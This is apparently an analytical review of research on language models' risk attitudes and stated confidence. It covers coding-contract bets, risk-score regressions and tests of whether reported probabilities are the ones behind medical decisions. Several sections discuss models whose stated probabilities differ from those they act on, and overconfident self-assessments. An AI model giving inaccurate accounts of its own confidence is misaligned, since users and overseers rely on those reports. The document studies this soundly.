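They set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, since the units of utility are arbitrary. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 when the model has earned nothing. Then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × u(−1) = 0, which gives u(−1) = −1.5, so losing a dollar counts one and a half times as much as gaining one.

Applying the same equation at neighbouring levels of profit gives the rest of the curve. If the threshold is also 0.6 at a profit of $1, then 0.6 × u(2) = 1, so u(2) is 1.67 and the second dollar adds only 0.67. If the threshold is 0.6 at a loss of $1, then u(−2) is −3.75.

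The researchers estimate the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion from this curve. Estimating the slopes from neighbouring whole dollars gives a measure of 4p − 2, which is 0.4 in the example. A model therefore counts as risk averse whenever its threshold p is above one half.

Thresholds accounted for nearly all of each model's decisions. All the utility functions rose with profit, and the models were risk averse at every profit level. For most models, risk aversion was roughly constant down to a loss of $2 and weaker for larger losses, a pattern Barkan and colleagues compare to prospect theory. They call the decisions approximately rational given the odds the models stated.

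Part of that conclusion follows from the method. The equation can be rearranged as:

u(w+1) − u(w) = [(1−p)/p] × [u(w) − u(w−1)]

Any threshold between 0 and 1 makes the factor in the first bracket positive, so the utility function must rise. A rising function is therefore not evidence of rationality, and the claim of rationality depends on how well the thresholds fit.

That fit is also easier to achieve than it looks. The researchers fitted each threshold to the same decisions they then used to score it. A model that accepts 95% of contracts regardless of its reports would score at least 95%, because a threshold of zero predicts that it always accepts. The ends of the curve also rest on very little evidence. Only two of the 512 sequences begin with eight unsolvable tasks, so the threshold at a loss of $8 comes from at most two decisions.

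Even if the thresholds are right, Rabin's argument about small bets counts against curved utility as the explanation. With a threshold of 0.6 throughout, each further dollar would be worth a third less than the one before. If the first dollar gained is worth 1 unit of utility, all possible gains add up to no more than 3 units, while losing $2 lowers utility by 3.75. Such a model would refuse a coin flip that risked $2, however much it could win. A model that gives the loss in each contract 1.5 times the weight of the gain would have the same thresholds without this absurd consequence.

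### Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline and GPT-4.1 did not

Two models show the range of behaviour. The October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 at first accepted far more contracts than it could complete. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, as a perfect forecaster would, and its profits rose. Its reported chances of success fell much less and stayed too high on average. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, barely changed its reports or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero.

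Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, which the researchers measured by how often a solvable task gets a higher reported probability than an unsolvable one. A model that is only moderately good at this can still profit by declining the tasks it rates lowest. If it accepts only the better-rated half of its contracts and succeeds at 65% of them, it earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 15 cents per contract offered, whereas accepting every contract would have earned nothing.

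Barkan and colleagues take the large fall in acceptance and the small fall in reported chances as a sign of high risk aversion. Suppose a model reports a 75% chance of success for half its contracts and 85% for the rest, and accepts any contract above 72%. If experience lowers every report by five points, the model goes from accepting all the contracts to accepting half. With a risk-neutral threshold of 50%, it would still accept them all after the same drop.

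The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract. Greater general ability did not guarantee this, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Every model's average reported chance of success was still above 50% at the end.

### Overconfidence in newer models

The newest models in the contract experiment are GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Several studies from 2026 have asked later models to predict their own success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult repairs to real software. A second copy of each model read the finished repair and estimated the chance it was correct. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before they started work, on 93 easier repairs from SWE-bench Lite.

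| Model | Tasks | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | SWE-bench Lite | 63% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Lite | 93% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 77% | 81% |

Overconfidence therefore persists on hard tasks, but not on all tasks. Opus 4.5 overstated its success by 34 points on the hard repairs and slightly understated it on the easier ones. Timing doesn't explain Gemini 3 Pro's error, because its estimates on the hard repairs averaged 99% before any work had begun. GPT-5.2's low estimates on the easier tasks may be partly an artefact, because it predicted its success in "one attempt", whereas the success rates come from runs in which it could test and revise its code.

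The gap also depends on the model. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its chances by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the errors grew to 15 and 41 points. Models can still be overconfident after they start working on a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through difficult web searches, Qwen3.5-122B estimated its chance of success at 77% on average, but it succeeded 31% of the time.

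None of these studies repeats the decision to accept or decline. Fradkin and Krishnan did simulate auctions for the repairs, but a formula set the bids. With a $2 penalty for failure, a model reporting probability p asked for:

(cost of the work + 2 × (1−p)) / p

At GPT-5.2's average report of 63%, this comes to at least $1.16, but no buyer in the simulation would pay more than $1. GPT-5.2 won 5% of its auctions and Gemini 3 Pro won 85%. Because the formula is risk neutral, we can't infer from its bids how either model would trade off risk for itself. The studies support Barkan and colleagues' finding of overconfidence, except on easier tasks, but do not test their finding of risk aversion on these models.

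### One reply, and an instruction to be careful

The contract prompt told the model to maximize its profit, which implies accepting any contract with a better than even chance of success. It also told the model to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed". Few people would call themselves confident at 51%. A model that took "confident" to mean at least 70% sure would have a threshold of 0.7 because it followed the instruction, whatever its own attitude to risk.

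The prompt added that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence and that the model should be more judicious afterwards. Sonnet 3.5 may have declined more contracts after its failures because of these instructions. Rerunning the experiment without them would show how much of the caution they produced.

Another difficulty is that the model gave its probability and its decision in one line, with the probability first. It could have fitted the decision to the number it had just written, or settled on a decision while reading the task and then written a number to match. Either would make its reports match its decisions more closely than if the researchers had collected the two separately. However, *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) finds that in games with hidden information, a model's stated belief and its action can disagree even at the moment it acts.

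In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) show how much it matters when confidence is measured. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, before it had the option to abstain. They then asked the questions again and told it to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied.

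Confidence from the earlier round and the stated level each helped predict whether GPT-4o would abstain. Confidence from the same round as the decision predicted abstention almost by itself, and the stated level added little. But that confidence already reflected the decision, so a close match between a probability and a choice made together is weak evidence that the probability came first.

The same experiments give some support to Barkan and colleagues' general approach, because they suggest that something like confidence drives these decisions. The researchers strengthened or weakened the internal activity associated with confidence in Gemma 3 27B, an open model. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed it hardest toward low confidence, and 7% of the time when they pushed it hardest toward high confidence.

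A model's stated confidence captures only part of that signal. The four models' stated confidence correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4 with the probabilities they assigned to their answers, and each measure helped predict abstention even when the other was known. A researcher who collects only one will miss something that affects the decision and may attribute its effect to risk attitude.

### A reporting scale that looks like risk aversion

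Collecting the probability in a separate conversation and removing the cautious instructions would not solve the deeper problem that a model may not report the probabilities it acts on. Suppose a model acts on accurate probabilities and weighs gains and losses equally, but always reports twice the odds it acts on. When it acts on a probability of 0.5, it reports 0.67.

| Probability the model acts on | Probability it reports | Decision on an even-money contract |
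|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.57 | Decline |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | Indifferent |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | Accept |

A researcher who sees only the last two columns finds a threshold of 0.67, calculates u(−1) = −2, and wrongly concludes that this risk-neutral model counts losses double. A model that does count losses double and reports exactly the probability it acts on would produce the same two columns. The same ambiguity arises when a pessimistic agent and a loss-averse one refuse the same bets, except that here the distortion is in the reported probability.

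Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a reported probability may not be the "true confidence" behind a decision. They reply that the reports strongly predict the decisions, and that the decisions are approximately rational if the reports are taken at face value. This is a reasonable answer if the worry is that the reports are noise, but the reports in the table also predict every decision. Prediction requires only that higher reports go with higher acting beliefs, whereas an estimate of risk aversion depends on the actual numbers. Stretching the scale of the reports changes the threshold without changing how well they predict decisions.

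Some of the apparent overconfidence could also come from models reporting higher chances than they act on. By the fifth contract, Sonnet 3.5 was accepting contracts at the right rate but still reporting chances that were too high. If its reports reflect its beliefs, it was both overconfident and risk averse, and the two errors cancelled out. A simpler possibility is that it acted on roughly correct probabilities and overstated them when asked. This can't explain its first few choices, or GPT-4.1's, because accepting well over half the contracts means acting as if most were solvable.

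The weaker risk aversion at large losses has a similar alternative explanation. A model that is $3 down has failed at least three contracts, so it has learned more about its limits than a model at zero. If it then reports probabilities closer to the ones it acts on, its measured threshold will fall even though its attitude to risk hasn't changed.

There is good evidence that reporting scales are distorted, and that they shift easily:

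- In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the confidence that models stated in words was on average 25 to 60 points higher than the probability they assigned to the same answers. The choice of measure alone could therefore decide whether a model looks cautious.
- Kaddour and colleagues asked some of the reviewing models to look for bugs before estimating. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points for repairs that worked and 12 points for those that didn't, so the new wording moved the whole scale without adding information about which repairs were good.
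- Kumaran and colleagues had to rescale GPT-4o's raw probabilities, which were far too extreme, before they matched its accuracy. On the rescaled measure, it abstained half the time at a confidence of 77%. If only two answers were in contention, the same point on the raw scale would be above 99%.

The distortion also varies with the confidence a model reports. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five models on newly generated reasoning questions. When GPT-4o and o1 reported complete certainty, they were right roughly 80% to 86% of the time. Each 10-point drop in their reported confidence was accompanied by a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. If that relationship is linear, they have an even chance of being right when they report about 87% confidence. A risk-neutral model that accepted bets exactly when its real chance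 of success exceeded one half would then have a reported-confidence threshold of 0.87, and would seem to weigh losses nearly seven times as heavily as gains.

Asking for the belief in more ways helps only partly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 questions about each case. Some questions called for a probability, and others for a decision under a stated threshold, stated costs of error or stated betting odds. They then looked for a single hidden belief that would account for all the answers. This worked well for the most capable models, and the belief inferred from some answers predicted the others. For weaker models, the numbers from one kind of question often didn't carry over to another, as one would expect if each kind had its own scale.

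But Smolin and Wilder set the scale of the hidden belief by assuming it matches the reported probabilities on average. If the reports are inflated, the estimated belief and decision thresholds will be too. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise uses reported probabilities in place of beliefs when it infers what a model values. Yamin and colleagues devised formal tests of whether a report reflects the belief behind an action, but a threshold alone can't show that the scale is inflated.

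### Measuring the threshold on known odds first

A researcher can separate the two explanations by measuring the model's threshold where its own reports play no part. Economists estimate beliefs and risk attitudes together in people for a similar reason. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) already gives models choices between lotteries with every probability stated. For the coding contracts, the design would have two stages:

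1. Offer contracts that win or lose $1 on a random draw, with stated chances of winning from 5% to 95%. Find the chance at which the model accepts half the time.
2. Offer contracts on the model's own code with the same payoffs, wording and running profit. In separate conversations, ask for its chance of success on each task, and find the report at which it accepts half the time.

If the model has the same attitude to risk in both kinds of contract, it acts on the same probability at both thresholds, so any difference between the thresholds must come from its reporting scale. Dividing the odds of the second threshold by the odds of the first shows how much the model inflates its reports.

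| Threshold with stated odds | Threshold in the model's reports on its own tasks | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | Risk neutral, and reports twice the odds it acts on |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | Counts losses double, and reports what it acts on |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | Counts losses 1.5 times, and reports twice the odds it acts on |

Barkan and colleagues' experiment supplies only the middle column, which can't distinguish the first two rows. With both thresholds, the researcher can also check whether the beliefs the model acts on are too high. If its threshold with stated odds is 0.6, it acts as if it has a 0.6 chance of solving tasks on the borderline between accepting and declining. The researcher can run the model on many such tasks, including those it declined. If it solves only 40% of them, its decisions are overconfident too.

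One pair of thresholds corrects the scale at only one point. Since the distortion varies along the scale, the researcher should repeat both stages with other payoffs. For example, if success earns $2 and failure loses $1, the risk-neutral threshold is one third, which tests a lower part of the scale.

Offerman and colleagues asked people for probabilities in a first stage and used the answers to correct their later reports. The same correction would not be enough for the model, because it could copy every stated figure from the prompt in the first stage and still inflate its chances on its own code.

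The design assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a model treats a bet on its own code like a bet on a random draw. A model that had learned people's dislike of vague odds would decline contracts on its own code that it would accept on a draw with the same probability, and the researcher would mistake this dislike for an inflated scale. Training may also have had the opposite effect, by making the model inclined to attempt any programming task a user offers.

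The researcher can remove part of the second difficulty by having the model write the code whether or not it takes the bet, and telling it so before it decides. Declining then no longer means refusing to do the work, so the model has no reason to accept a contract just to be able to help. It also can't profit by writing bad code, because the only bet on offer pays for success.

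## Drone flight, triage and investment: comparing decisions at equal reported risk

Many decisions involve a danger that is less clearly defined than whether the code passes in a programming contract. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate such danger from 0 to 100 and compared what different models did at the same rating. They reason that if two agents see equal danger and one acts more boldly, they must differ in risk attitude. They conclude that most models have a stable attitude that carries over from one task to another. The models' behaviour does follow a regular pattern, but a danger rating is a poor substitute for a probability, so something other than risk attitude may explain the pattern.

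### Three tasks and a five-step scale

| Task | What the agent cannot see | Risk score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a drone across a grid | Wind that pushes the drone sideways | Danger of the environment, rated after the flight | Up and down moves compared with forward moves |
| Triage of a simulated patient | How severe the condition is | The patient's risk, rated at the time of the decision | Urgency level from 1 (immediate) to 5 (non-urgent) |
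| Investment in three assets | Whether the market is calm or turbulent | The market's risk, rated in the same reply as the decision | Share of money in each asset |

Six models from 2025 did each task 100 times under randomly varied conditions, and 100 people did the same tasks in a browser. Only triage has five built-in levels. For drone flight and investment, a clustering algorithm sorted everyone's results into five groups, which the researchers ranked from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest).

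To relate scores to decisions, Sun and colleagues use ordered logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that come in ranked steps. If x is the score divided by 100 and Y is the decision, the model is:

log[P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = θₖ − β × x, for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

The left side is the log odds that the agent chooses step k or something more cautious. The slope β, which the researchers call risk sensitivity, measures how fast these log odds change as the score rises. It was negative for every model in every task, so higher scores went with more cautious decisions. The four constants θₖ set the general level of caution.

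The fitted equation gives an average decision for each possible score. The researchers measure the agent's risk attitude as the area under this curve from a score of 0 to 100. It ranges from 1 for an agent that always makes the most cautious decision to 5 for one that always makes the boldest.

An invented example with three patients shows what the area measures. For simplicity, the areas here come from straight lines through the three points, kept between 1 and 5.

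| Agent | Scores for the three patients | Urgency levels chosen | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 50, 70 | 4, 3, 2 | 3.0 |
| B | 50, 70, 90 | 4, 3, 2 | 3.8 |
| C | 30, 50, 70 | 3, 2, 1 | 2.2 |

Agents A and C give the same scores but make different decisions. If the scores mean the same thing to both, C is more cautious than A.

Agents A and B treat every patient identically, yet B gets a much higher area because it rated the patients as more at risk. B may believe the danger is greater and tolerate it, or it may believe exactly what A believes and add 20 points when asked, which is the problem of inflated reports from the coding contracts. The regression cannot distinguish these two cases. If an agent acts on x but reports x + c, the same decisions fit an equation with the same slope and with θₖ + βc in place of θₖ. The whole overstatement is absorbed into the constants and so is counted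 as part of the agent's "attitude".

The area under the curve also covers scores the agent may never give. If a model's scores all fall between 50 and 80, the other 70% of the range contains no data, and the area there depends on the curve shape the researchers assumed.

### Five models keep their order and Grok 4 does not

In a separate test, the researchers gave each model the same low-, moderate- and high-risk conditions 30 times each. The second column below is the standard deviation of the repeated scores as a percentage of their mean. The third is the share of trials in which a model made its most common decision for scores in a similar range. Both are averages over the three tasks. The ranks come from the main experiment and run from 1 (most cautious) to 6 (boldest).

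| Model | Variation in scores | Most common decision | Rank, drone | Rank, triage | Rank, investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 20.2% | 96.3% | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Most models gave similar answers each time they were given the same case. Qwen3 Max's high variation comes almost entirely from the drone task, where it was 51.6%. Grok 4 was the least consistent in its decisions, and in triage it made its most common decision only 66% of the time. Consistency alone doesn't show that a model bases its decision on its score, because a model given the same case 30 times could repeat both without using the score to decide.

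Grok 4 is the boldest of the six models in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The other five models keep the same order in all three tasks. For those five, Sun and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 1.00 (p = 0.017), where 0 means no agreement between rankings and 1 means perfect agreement. With Grok 4 included, W falls to 0.62, and the same approximate test gives a p-value of about 0.10.

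Leaving out the exception after seeing the results is a weakness, but the agreement among the other five models is still unlikely to be luck. The chance that three random orderings of five models all match is 1 in 14,400. Even if a researcher could drop any one of six models to get a match, the chance would be at most 1 in 2,400.

The order therefore has a stable cause, but that cause could be a habit of reporting. A model that tends to give high numbers on any scale from 0 to 100 would look bold in every task, just as agent B does. All the models faced the same fixed conditions, so one could check whether the models that rank as bold also give higher scores to the same patient. Mikaelson and colleagues avoided this problem by stating even odds in the prompt, so the stability they found in most frontier models does not depend on the models' own ratings.

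Grok 4's results also matter in practice, because a company that had tested it on triage and investment would have expected a very careful drone pilot. The drone measure may partly explain the mismatch. It counts up and down moves as corrections for the wind, but the wind pushes the drone left or right, and moving up or down cannot undo that. Such moves mainly take the drone around walls, or away from walls it might be blown into. A high count may therefore reflect poor route-finding as much as caution.

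### A risk score may already contain the attitude

A risk score combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be. One triage nurse might rate a patient at 60 because of a 10% chance of death, and another might give the same score for a 70% chance of a broken wrist. Their scores match, but their beliefs about what will happen differ. Judging how much worse death is than a broken wrist also depends on values, so the score already includes some of what the method is supposed to measure separately.

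People's ratings of risk also depend on how attractive an option is. In *On the perception and operationalization of risk perception*, Ganzach, Ellis and colleagues (2008) asked business students how risky they found 12 investments. The researchers had chosen the payoffs so that average and spread were unrelated. For example, an even chance of $20 or $80 has the same spread as an even chance of $100 or $160. The ratings rose with the spread, with an average correlation of 0.53, but fell as the average payoff rose, with a correlation of −0.28. The researchers suggest that people often decide how much they like an option first and derive the risk rating from that. They still consider this single question a better measure than the longer questionnaire they compared it with.

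If a model does the same, its score partly follows from its preference. Suppose one model dislikes volatile assets and therefore calls the market dangerous, gives it a score of 80 and invests cautiously. A second model without this dislike gives the same market a 40 and invests boldly. Both could lie on the same curve, in which case the method would show no difference in attitude between them.

Another problem in the drone task is that the model rates the danger after the flight, when it sees a summary of its collisions, its remaining battery and how the flight ended. A model that flies recklessly hits more walls and may then rate the environment as more dangerous, which would raise the score that the researchers use to explain its recklessness. The decision may also influence the rating directly. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of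 Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models become more confident in a choice they have already made. The model did see a running risk estimate during the flight and had to give a new number at each step, but Sun and colleagues interpret that number as an estimate of the wind and leave it out of the analysis.

Triage has the opposite difficulty, because the score and the decision are too similar. Urgency level 2 is defined as a "high-risk situation requiring rapid attention", so a model that rates a patient at 85 and then assigns level 2 may have described the patient twice without weighing any risks.

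### Expected benefit is missing from the regression

Psychologists have compared risk-taking with perceived risk for decades. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* differs from the older work in leaving out what the agent hopes to gain. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked students how likely they were to do things such as bungee jumping or cheating in an exam, how risky each was and how much they expected to benefit. They fitted this equation separately for each person and each area of life:

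willingness = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

A bold choice may come from seeing little risk, expecting a large benefit or minding risk less. Only the last, measured by b, the weight on perceived risk, counts as attitude. When Weber and colleagues looked only at willingness to take risks, none of 116 students was risk averse in all five areas. When they used the sign of b instead, 99 were averse to perceived risk in all or most areas. Most of the students who took risks thought that the risks were small or the benefits large. These results support separating perception from attitude. *Perceived risk attitudes* (1997) also supports this, since most investors in it kept the same preference for perceived risk in two series of decisions.

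In the investment task, differences in expected benefit could easily explain why models choose differently. Each model sees 60 steps of past prices. In a calm market, the most volatile asset rises about 5% on average over that time, but luck typically moves it by about 12% in either direction. Two models may agree that the market's risk is 60 while only one believes that a lucky rise will continue. That model buys more of the asset because of a false belief about returns, but in the regression this looks like a bolder attitude to risk. Sun and colleagues asked the models whether each asset was trending up or down and how confident they were. Adding those answers to the regression would be a useful first check.

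The older work by Weber and colleagues also defines risk attitude differently, as the slope on perceived risk, which Sun and colleagues call sensitivity. The students' slopes mostly had the same sign, but their sizes did not correlate from one area to another. The order of the models' slopes also changed across tasks. The six models therefore do not show, by the older definition, the consistent attitude that the title claims for some of them.

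### Six models and a claim about traits

Running each model 100 times per task makes that model's estimate more precise, but the claim that risk attitude is a general trait of models still rests on six cases. Research on people also suggests caution. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 579,114 people on 358 measures of risk attitude. The measures agreed poorly with one another, and the researchers question whether they capture the same thing. Behavioural tasks such as lotteries were also much less reliable than asking people how willing they are to take risks.

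The comparison with people has a related problem. Sun and colleagues find that the models' attitudes cover a narrower range than people's and attribute this to alignment training, but the experiment included no models without that training for comparison. The smaller number of models could narrow the range, because six draws from a normal distribution span, on average, about half the range of 100 draws. People also had at most 15 minutes per task, which probably made their individual curves less exact and so more spread out.

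### Asking for the probability of a named event

The simulations already contain events whose probabilities could replace the score. In the investment task, a researcher could ask the model for the probability that the market is now turbulent. The simulated market is turbulent about 40% of the time, so 40% is the right answer for someone who has seen no prices. In triage, the researcher could ask for the probability that the patient's condition is now severe, and in the drone task, the probability that the wind will push the drone at least two cells on the next step. The model should answer before it acts, and the event should not depend on what it does.

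We can check a 70% probability of turbulence against how often the market is turbulent, but a market-risk score of 70 has no true value to compare it with. If the market is turbulent in only half the cases where a model reports 70%, those reports are 20 percentage points too high. Two models' reports of 70% also refer to the same event, so a comparison of their decisions is much easier to interpret.

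A probability can also be compared with the penalties for mistakes. Suppose that missing a severe case is four times as bad as treating a mild one as urgent. The optimal policy is to escalate whenever the probability of a severe case exceeds 1/(1+4), or 20%. An agent that waits until 40% acts as if a miss were only 1.5 times as bad. The area under Sun and colleagues' curve has no such reference point. An area of 3 is the middle of the scale, but it does not indicate risk neutrality. In triage, a low area may be correct, because the task penalizes missed emergencies more heavily than false alarms.

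Naming the event would still not fully distinguish agents A and B. Suppose their numbers are now probabilities of a severe condition, and A's are calibrated. B's are then 20 points too high, but B may believe them or may be reporting higher probabilities than it believes. As with the coding contracts, telling B the probability would help show which. B chose level 3 when it reported 70% itself. If it chooses level 3 again when told the chance is 70%, it probably acts on the numbers it reports and accepts more risk than A. If it switches to level 2, as A does at 70%, it was probably acting on a lower probability than it reported.

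## Medical diagnosis: testing whether a reported probability is the one behind the decision

A doctor can confirm or rule out heart disease, so a model's stated probability of heart disease can be checked against the true outcome, unlike a danger rating. But a model that reports a 30% chance may base its decision on a different number, or on none. Yamin and colleagues devised two tests of whether a reported probability could be the belief behind a decision. The tests require no assumption about how heavily the model weighs a missed disease or a false alarm.

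For each patient, a researcher needs the probability the model reports, the action it chooses, and whether the patient has the disease. Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, using the same description of the patient. Asking for the probability therefore can't influence the decision, although it can with people, and the model can't adjust one answer to fit the other, as the models in Barkan and colleagues' study could.

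### The agents the tests allow for

Language models don't always treat the same patient the same way, so Yamin and colleagues base the tests on their model of an agent that chooses imperfectly. If λ(a) is the probability of taking action a, and p is the agent's belief that the patient is ill, the agent maximizes:

Σ λ(a) × [p × u(a, ill) + (1−p) × u(a, well)] − C(λ)

The sum is the expected utility, and the penalty C depends only on how the agent spreads its choices across the options. The definition covers agents that follow the softmax rule, agents pulled toward a default policy, agents whose preferences vary at random, and agents that prepare for the worst of several possible utility functions.

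The utilities and the penalty must be the same for every patient. The patient's description can affect the choice only by changing p.

### Whether the decision contains information missing from the report

If such an agent acts on the probability it reports, it treats all patients with the same report alike. It may diagnose some of them and not others, but only by chance. The patients it diagnoses should therefore be ill just as often as those it doesn't:

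P(ill | report, action) = P(ill | report)

Statisticians would call the report a sufficient statistic, because it contains everything the agent used to judge whether the patient was ill. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and then makes these decisions:

| Decision | Patients | Number ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose heart disease | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Rule it out | 120 | 20 | 17% |
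| Total | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The reports are perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the patients are ill, but they fail the sufficiency test because the decisions help predict which patients are ill even among those with the same report. Predicting 30% for every patient gives a mean squared error of 0.21. Using the decision to predict 50% for some patients and 17% for the others lowers the error by 13%, to 0.183.

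A general taste or distaste for risk can't explain this table. A very cautious model might diagnose all 200 patients. A model close to its decision threshold might diagnose 80 at random, but then about 24 of those 80 would be ill, not 40. Yamin and colleagues prove that the same holds for agents with loss aversion and probability weighting. When a model fails the test, its reported probability has left something out.

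The omission may be harmless. A model that acts on 26% for one patient and 34% for another might round both to 30% when asked for a probability. Its decisions would then reflect a difference missing from its reports, although it has not concealed anything.

A model can also fail the test because its preferences vary between patients. Suppose 20% of the younger patients and 40% of the older ones are ill, but the model reports 30% for everyone. If it considers a missed diagnosis worse in an older patient, it will diagnose illness in older patients more often, and its decisions will predict illness better than its reports do. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish this preference from a belief that older patients are more often ill, and choose to count both as belief.

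### Whether choices move with the report

A model can pass the sufficiency test even if its reports have nothing to do with its decisions. If it reports random numbers and diagnoses patients at random, its decisions contain no information about who is ill, so they add nothing to the reports. A model that reports the true probability and then decides by the first letter of the patient's name would also pass.

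The monotonicity test addresses this. For each action, let d(a) be how much more the action is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is well:

d(a) = u(a, ill) − u(a, well)

For a model that prefers correct diagnoses, d is high for diagnosing the disease and low for ruling it out. Let q(a, p) be how often the model takes action a when it reports p. For any two reports p < p′, the test requires:

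Σ q(a, p) × d(a) ≤ Σ q(a, p′) × d(a)

Suppose d is 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0.5 for deferring the decision and 0 for ruling the disease out. When the model reports a 20% probability of disease, it diagnoses 10% of patients, defers on 20% and rules the disease out in 70%, so the sum of d weighted by these shares is 0.20. When it reports 40%, the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%, and the sum is 0.50. The model passes the test for this pair of reports because the sum rises with the reported probability.

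The inequality follows from the definition of the agent. Let q be the agent's choice probabilities at belief p, q′ its choice probabilities at p′, and v the list of expected utilities. Each set of choices must be at least as good as the other at its own belief:

q · v(p) − C(q) ≥ q′ · v(p) − C(q′)

q′ · v(p′) − C(q′) ≥ q · v(p′) − C(q)

Adding the two lines cancels the penalties. An action's expected utility is u(a, well) + p × d(a), which leaves (p′ − p) × Σ (q′(a) − q(a)) × d(a) ≥ 0. Since p′ is larger than p, the sum over actions can't be negative.

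Yamin and colleagues don't know a model's values of d, so they search for values that would make its choices pass the test. With only two actions, a model can pass only if the share of patients it diagnoses moves in one direction as the reported probability rises. A model fails, whatever its utilities are, if it diagnoses 10% of patients when it reports a probability of 20%, 50% when it reports 40%, and 20% when it reports 60%.

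However, the search also allows diagnoses to either rise or fall with the reported probability. A model that diagnosed fewer patients as its reported probability rose would be accepted as an agent that prefers wrong diagnoses. A researcher willing to assume that a correct diagnosis is better than an incorrect one can exclude this case by requiring d to be higher for diagnosing the disease than for ruling it out.

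### Why these two conditions are enough

Any agent of the assumed kind that acts on the probabilities it reports must satisfy both conditions. Yamin and colleagues also prove the converse, with a slightly looser requirement on the penalty. If a model's reports and choices satisfy both conditions, some agent of this kind could believe the reported probabilities and produce the same data.

The proof constructs that agent from the observed choice frequencies. When choices shift in the required way, a standard theorem in convex analysis gives a penalty under which these frequencies are optimal for each report. The agent draws its actions from them and ignores everything else about the patient. Because the model passed the sufficiency test, its own actions also contain no information about the illness beyond what is in the report, so the constructed agent reproduces the whole pattern of reports,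 actions and diagnoses.

Therefore, no analysis of the same data could reject the reports without adding an assumption about the model's utilities. The data are consistent with the model holding the beliefs it reports, but they do not show that it does.

### Four medical tasks and four model settings

Two of the tasks use real records. In one, the model judges whether a patient has structural heart disease from details such as age, sex and electrocardiogram findings. In the other, it judges whether someone has diabetes or prediabetes from answers to a US health survey. The remaining two tasks concern fever in children and colic in crying infants, and their cases come from probability models that a pediatrician built.

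The researchers drew 200 cases for each task and repeated each question five times. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning. To obtain a decision, they asked whether the model could decide and what it would choose if it had to. They recorded the result as diagnosing the condition, ruling it out or deferring the decision.

They measured failures of sufficiency in two ways. The first was to estimate the mutual information between the action and the true diagnosis among patients with the same report, which is zero if the report is sufficient. The 95% interval was above zero in all 16 combinations of task and model, so sufficiency failed in every one.

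To measure the size of the failures, the researchers trained a random forest, a standard prediction method, to predict the diagnosis, first from the report alone and then from the report and the action together. The table shows the percentage by which adding the action reduced the squared error. A negative figure means the predictions got worse, and an asterisk marks a reduction whose 95% interval lies above zero.

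| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4* | 9.9* | 22.4* | 14.6* |
| Infant crying | 6.3 | 6.9* | −3.5 | 11.1* |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9* | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.1* |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the reported probabilities are imperfect but the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is fair on average but less fair for heart disease, where DeepSeek-R1's decisions reduced the error by more than a fifth.

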